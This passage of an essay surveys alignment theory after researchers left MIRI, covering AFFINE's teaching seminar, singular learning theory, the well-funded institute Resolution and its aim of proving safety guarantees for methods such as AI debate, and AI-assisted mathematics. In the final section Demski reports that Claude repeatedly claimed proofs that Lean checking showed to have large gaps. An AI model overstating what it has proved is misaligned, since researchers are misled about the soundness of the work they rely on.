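ILIAD gave theorists a place to meet and publish. AFFINE, which had not become the home the former team needed, turned to teaching newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to host about 35 people at a chateau in the Czech countryside. A private funder agreed to cover the cost, and 30 people attended from late April to late May 2026. Demski, Ngo and Kosoy were among the mentors.

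Participants picked a topic, read and talked about it until they understood it, and then taught it to one another. AFFINE wanted no new research from the month and did not expect any from the year-long fellowship it hoped would follow.

This was a deliberate response to how the field rewards work. AFFINE holds that every incentive based on output "quietly punishes" slow attention to the least understood parts of the problem. Most training programmes expect results within a few months, and status and money go to results that others can easily recognise. In a field without settled concepts, the only reliable way to produce results that quickly is to accept an existing description of the problem and work within it. The organisers think that some newcomers could do useful foundational work but learn to choose easier questions instead. Wentworth had made a similar argument, but he partly blamed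 the technical background of the people the field recruits, while AFFINE mainly blames the conditions they work under.

Several researchers supported the claim in comments on the funding request. Lucius Bushnaq often had the impression that graduates of MATS had not even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought that most programmes do not give people space to think about the core problems. He guessed that alignment is too hard for humans to solve any time soon, but he recommended paying for the seminar and the fellowship. He wrote that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, so the benefits of a single month could be lost without longer support. These are impressions from people who wanted the project to go ahead, and none of them compared what graduates of different programmes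 went on to do.

Other comments were more critical. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, objected that the organisers did not seem to know how to produce good researchers. In his experience, people avoid the hard problem by studying mathematics or reading other people's work, where the path is clearer. A seminar devoted to existing ideas could encourage this. Ngo supported the plan but thought it often counterproductive to persuade people that alignment is hard. He wanted them to leave with a sense of why it is interesting, and feared that selecting for good team players might exclude some of the best scientists.

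Even in a chateau, the organisers found it hard to remove the pressure for results. Participants still expected to be judged on their output and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers stopped everything halfway through the month to tell people they were focusing far too much on producing something visible. The organisers thought it helped to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, not something that could be finished in a month.

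AFFINE's organizers admitted that they could not measure whether the participants now thought more freely. They dismissed the value of numbers but reported that participants would recommend the seminar with an average strength of 9.1 out of 10 and rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These ratings are weak evidence of better thinking, because they were collected a month after a free retreat. AFFINE's argument implies that stronger evidence will be hard to get, since a funder will see little difference between a successful seminar and a failed one in the first year.

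Money remained short. The organisers had estimated that another $60,000 would be enough to start a small fellowship. A full one, with about ten people for eleven more months, would bring the total cost to $1.6 million. After the seminar, AFFINE still hoped to start a fellowship, and asked for enough to pay its three core staff the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January.

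### Theory that studies neural networks

Some of the people who wanted to strengthen agent foundations had tried to broaden it before the team left MIRI. In a 2023 dialogue, three of them discussed what they would do for the field with two capable staff and $500,000. They used "agent foundations" to mean any conceptual or formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, including approaches far from MIRI's logic and decision theory. One argued, as others had, that too few people had worked on theories of agency for anyone to call the task impossible. Another said that good funders, like venture capitalists, make many specific bets and expect most to fail. They considered sending junior people who knew the alignment literature to assist senior academics whose methods might apply to alignment.

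Participants also discussed how far the field should adapt. One asked whether it should become more like an ordinary academic subject. Another wanted it to exchange ideas closely with interpretability, evaluations and other applied work. A third wanted academics who believed in theory but also accepted that large language models were here to stay. This interest in connecting theory with trained models could reflect the influence of the empirical culture, or simply a judgement about what powerful AI was likely to be.

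After MIRI's retreat, one defender of the field used this broader definition against a critic who had cited MIRI's pessimism. The defender agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the work MIRI had been funding would probably not yield many useful results. But he thought it wrong to extend that verdict to all agent foundations. He had more hope for four other lines of work:

- natural abstractions, Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts
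- singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what a network learns and when
- computational mechanics, the study of what a system must keep track of in order to predict a process
- incomplete preferences, the study of agents that do not rank every pair of outcomes

As far as he knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had considered only the first of these.

The objection is logically sound, since a judgement about one approach does not settle the prospects of another. But it stretches agent foundations to include singular learning theory, which is a theory of trained networks. Neither Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 agenda nor Demski's work on trust depends on how a network learns. Whether agent foundations survived leaving MIRI therefore depends partly on which work one counts as part of it.

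Research on singular learning theory has been much better funded than the former team's work. Timaeus, a small research organisation, developed the theory's application to alignment under Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics. The 2023 dialogue had mentioned him as an academic whose field bore on alignment. Manifund gives some people money to pass on to projects they choose, and Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, was one of them. Manifund believes that early public comments by Hubinger and another of these donors probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had turned Demski down.

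In June 2026 Murfet and several colleagues joined researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute to launch a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given MIRI roughly $14 million over six years. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, several times the combined staff of all the specialist theory organisations in the 2025 LessWrong survey.

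The new institute, Resolution, has a motive similar to that of Fallenstein and Soares. It wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long tasks in the world, where developers cannot control the conditions. It thinks that AI companies' methods mostly react to failures and give little insight into when the next failure will come.

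One of Resolution's aims is to prove what it calls an asymptotic guarantee. Such a theorem would show that a training method, such as debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Logical induction's theorems also concern only the long run, but MIRI did not expect machine learning researchers to use that result. Resolution accepts that it will have to make assumptions that real networks do not strictly satisfy, and it plans experiments to bring actual training closer to the theorem's conditions.

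Its founders also want different theories to fill one another's gaps. For example, a theorem might show that two debating systems are safe once each has settled on its best strategy. That result is useful only if ordinary training leads them to those strategies, and learning theory might show whether it does. Similarly, singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, and research on human oversight might show which behaviour to encourage at that point.

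Resolution lists agent foundations, under game theory, among its areas of interest. But it will start with divisions for only some of those areas, and it expects to apply ideas from research agendas with long-term goals to existing language models. Agent foundations would then supply ideas to a programme that mainly studies trained networks.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is growing too, according to Resolution, and so is Simplex, another small theory group. Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, the source of infra-Bayesianism, starts from ideal learners instead of existing networks. It remains small. Coefficient Giving is among its funders but has given far more to theories of neural networks.

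That pattern supports the view that theory prospers when it studies the systems that companies are building, but it does not show that the connection to neural networks alone won Resolution its funding. Irving had helped to develop human feedback training at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the founders argued that one large organisation would be easier to fund and better able to protect the most advanced models. The former MIRI researchers had no common leader or agenda and offered funders nothing comparable. Resolution also applied when Coefficient Giving was making larger grants and moving faster. A well-led agent foundations institute might have done better in 2026 than Demski did in 2024, though probably not as well as Resolution.

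### When mathematics becomes cheap

Resolution also wants to be large so that it can work quickly. Its founders think AI systems can now make nontrivial progress in theory, and they cite a recent case in which AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. They also think theory suits automation better than experiments aimed at a score, because proofs give researchers another way to filter out false progress. They want to buy large amounts of computing power to automate this work. But they write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current systems lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

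In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), Demski describes two months of agent foundations research with Anson Berns, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. They studied when one logical inductor, representing human thought as it improves over time, can justifiably trust another, representing an AI. They asked Claude for proofs and had it check them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

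Demski felt that the model had passed a tipping point, because he could keep making progress in a way that was new to him. Yet he could not confidently say that it was faster than his old way of doing research. Several times the checking exposed large gaps between what the model claimed and what it had proved. Lean does not check whether a theorem describes anything real, and it is easy to make a proof go through by adding assumptions. Demski had not yet read the formal proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results himself, and expected to need at least two more to have a rough draft that he had written and checked.

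He thinks this also changes how readers should judge mathematical work. An impressive model is now weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought hard about the subject. This should hurt agent foundations more than most research, since outsiders have few other ways to judge it.

AFFINE's organisers expect AI to improve fastest at problems that someone has already stated precisely, so they want to train people to find the right questions.

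MIRI parted with its theorists because it thought their results would come too late. Faster proofs could weaken that reason, but Demski's evidence suggests that the gain so far is in the part of the work that was easiest to specify. His results on trust still leave out much of the problem he set himself. They use a simple decision theory that he considers naive, and they ignore self-fulfilling predictions.
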